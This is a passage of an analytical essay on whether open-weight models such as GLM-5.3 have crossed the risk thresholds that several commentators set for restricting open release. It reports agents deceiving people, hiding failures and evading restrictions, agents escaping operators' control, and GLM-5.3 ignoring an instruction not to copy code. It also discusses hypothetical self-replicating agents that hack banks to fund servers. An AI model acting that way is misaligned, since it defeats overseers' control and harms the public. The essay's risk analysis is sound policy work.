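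Tom's Hardware also argued that running an altered GLM-5.3 at a useful speed would take an enormous amount of computing power. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* puts the published model at 320 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would need seven graphics cards with 48 gigabytes of memory each. Few hobbyists own that much hardware, but a criminal group could rent it. The $20.40 attack required none of this hardware, because that figure is based on what Z.ai charges to use the model on its own servers.

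Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, raised a different objection on 6 October. He thought the case for banning open models was weaker because nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after Z.ai published the weights (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). This is a fair point against anyone who predicted immediate disaster, but attackers need time to build a new tool into their work, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used, if any.

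### What Hugging Face did with an open model

The best real example of open weights helping defenders is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to analyse the July 2026 break-in after a closed model refused to help. Philip Rathle, chief technology officer of the database company Neo4j, cites the case in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* as evidence that open models have a part in cyber defence. He says Hugging Face relied on them because it had no access to sufficiently capable closed models.

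Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 only about a month before. If open models had trailed by a year or two, as Richard Ngo preferred, Hugging Face would have had to use a much weaker model. The short lag that undermines Millidge's condition helped the defender here.

The case is limited evidence for open release in general. Hugging Face used the model to work out what had happened, which is easier than stopping an attack in progress. A closed model could have done the same job if its maker had allowed it. Anthropic's programme for trusted defenders had helped them find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, so companies can give defenders access to models without publishing weights. But an organisation that has just discovered an intruder may not have time to apply, and it can use a model it has already downloaded without anyone's approval.

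Defenders may be ahead so far. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now*, Joshua Saxe, formerly Meta's technical lead for AI security, discusses why AI has favoured them and how states will train open models such as GLM and Kimi further to make cyber weapons. A state could do this to a model that scores modestly in public tests, which measure only the version the developer released.

### AI research and self-replication

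The evidence on Greenblatt's first limit is indirect. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that GLM-5.3 ranked second on FrontierSWE, an independent test of difficult software projects, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. GLM-5.2 ranked fifth. GLM-5.3's average placing across the tasks was 4.50, against 2.88 for Fable 5. KrASIA cautions that this does not mean GLM-5.3 matches Fable 5 in every area.

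Software engineering is only part of AI research, so a model can be very good at it without making research 1.5 times as fast. Suppose a team spends 40 per cent of its time writing code, and a model makes that work three times as fast. The same research would then take about 73 per cent as long, so the team would work about 1.4 times as fast overall. Reaching 1.5 would require coding to be six times as fast. Even that might not be enough if the team spends most of its time waiting for experiments to finish on scarce chips. Greenblatt noted that the answer depends on how far computing power limits progress.

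No public study appears to have measured how much an open model speeds up AI research. The danger would also depend on who used the model. A company with a better closed model gains nothing from GLM-5.3, and a hobbyist without chips cannot run the experiments. An open model that passed Greenblatt's limit would mainly help organisations with plenty of computing power but no frontier model, such as a government or a second-tier company.

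No one has published a measurement of self-replication for the newest open models either, though the hacking tests cover some of the skills involved. In Irregular's simulations, GLM-5.3 broke into protected services, moved through networks and coordinated work on several machines, but it failed most of the scenarios. To keep itself running on the internet, a model would have to complete many such steps in sequence and buy or steal computing power, while people tried to remove it.

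Elizabeth Seger's 2023 scenario began with a model stealing its own weights from the developer. An open model can skip that step because anyone can already copy it. It would still have to find hardware, and a copy of GLM-5.3 would need at least seven cards of the size described above, so most hacked home computers would be of no use to it.

There is even less evidence about new biological weapons. The best trial so far tested whether novices could carry out steps towards making a known virus, which is very different from inventing one. Judging whether open models have reached Greenblatt's third limit would require tests of whether they help trained scientists do original research, and no developer of an open model appears to have published any.

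### Does anyone have a plan for loss of control?

Andrew Dickson opposes regulating open models for now. In a February 2026 post, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, he went through the defences that Dario Amodei had proposed in a long essay on AI risk and argued that nearly all of them depend on the company keeping the weights private. Even perfect control of Claude by Anthropic does nothing about an open model that thousands of strangers are running, many of them without precautions.

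Some of those strangers might remove the precautions on purpose. Dickson expects people to let AI agents act without restrictions, as an experiment or to make money on financial markets, in which case an open model could act freely without first escaping anyone's control.

Dickson had raised the problem with Daniel Kokotajlo in 2025, in the comments under *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models…*. Kokotajlo is the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligent AI arrives within a few years and which hardly covers open models. Dickson asked how a rogue AI could be terrifying in 2027 if an open model with the same abilities, released a year later, was not worth mentioning.

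Kokotajlo replied, without much confidence, that by then the leading companies or governments would have an army of superintelligent systems. These could detect and stop a terrorist group using an open model, or limit the damage if the group succeeded. He said this depended on how fast AI improved, and that the scenario had little room for the subject.

Dickson thought Kokotajlo's reply assumed that worldwide surveillance of people who use open models would be in place within about two years. Few AI leaders publicly advocate such surveillance, and Amodei has warned against mass surveillance even by democracies. Dickson also doubted that any one country could impose it on the rest. His strongest objection was that, as he saw it, early forms of the danger had already appeared, but the superintelligent AIs meant to guard against it had not. Kokotajlo's reply works if progress is fast enough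 to keep that gap brief. It fails if AI spends several years at a level where it is dangerous but can't police the world.

Alexander gives a different reply, that the users of an open model lack the computing power to improve on it. Pukar Hamal, a security executive quoted in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, makes a similar point about the makers of open models. He says China lacks the advanced chips and data to compete at the frontier.

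The argument is stronger for users than for makers, since Z.ai came within about four months of the leaders at hacking despite having too few chips to lead. A commenter under Dickson's 2025 post gave a reason to doubt it for users too. Someone had spent about $4,500 on further training for a very small model and made it competitive with frontier models at high-school mathematics, though it was terrible at everything else. The commenter concluded that a single good research paper might one day show people how to make a mid-sized open model far more capable at little cost, which is close to the overhang that worried Millidge.

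A lack of chips also rules out little of what a model could do without getting smarter. An agent that hacks banks to pay for its own servers is dangerous even if its abilities never improve, and running a model takes far less computing power than training one. Alexander's argument is a good reason to think that an individual with an open model won't start an intelligence explosion, but a weaker reason to think that nobody will lose control of the model.

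So far the known escapes have involved closed models. The Straits Times cites a Reuters count of at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, hid failures or tried to get round restrictions. Reuters found no evidence that any of these agents had escaped its operators' control, which agents at American companies had done. In a minor case, Irregular saw GLM-5.3 copy code from memory after researchers had told it not to. The lack of known escapes by open models is only moderately reassuring, because OpenAI could investigate its own agents, while nobody monitors open models on private machines.

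### Where each limit stands

| Limit | Evidence by late 2026 | Reached? |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt: AI research perhaps 1.5 times as fast | Close to the frontier in software engineering; no public measurement of research | Cannot be judged |
| Greenblatt: autonomous replication | Some of the skills, but most long attacks fail | No sign of it, but little direct testing |
| Greenblatt: research into new biological weapons | Public trials cover novices and known viruses | Cannot be judged |
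| Millidge: open models stop trailing by a wide margin | About four months behind at hacking, by CAISI's estimate | Probably |
| Millidge: open models push the frontier | GLM-5.3 well behind GPT-6 Astra in long attacks | No |
| Millidge: published agents that escape and survive | No known case | No |
| Alexander: a first small disaster | No serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by early October | Not on the public evidence |

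Millidge gave no number for his margin, so whether it has held depends on what he meant. When he wrote in November 2023, GPT-4 was already eight months old and open models were still months away from matching it. A lag of about four months is hard to describe as the same situation "approximately maintained". It is also shorter than the year or two that Ngo preferred. Z.ai's two-week delay fell short of Sam Marks's procedure too, in which a company would decide how long to wait based on the state of society's defences.

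Alexander's first incident is the one whose occurrence is hardest to judge. The Hugging Face break-in caused alarm, but closed models carried it out. In late October a run of serious software flaws became public, including some in PHP and GitLab, which developers around the world use, and people began to speak of "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. But defenders using closed models also find and report flaws, so a surge in reports does not show that attackers are using open ones. An attack would need identifiable victims and a known link to AI to count as Alexander's foreshock, and it would need a link to open weights in particular to lead to a ban on them.

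It is unclear whether any of the three has changed position. Greenblatt and Millidge wrote long before GLM-5.3, and Alexander posted in the month it launched, before Anthropic and CAISI published their tests. Dickson held the same position in February 2026 as in May 2025. Lambert has at least reopened the question in public. On 30 October his best guess was that people were working harder than ever behind the scenes to patch the internet, and he took reports of overstretched security teams as a sign that the system was working.
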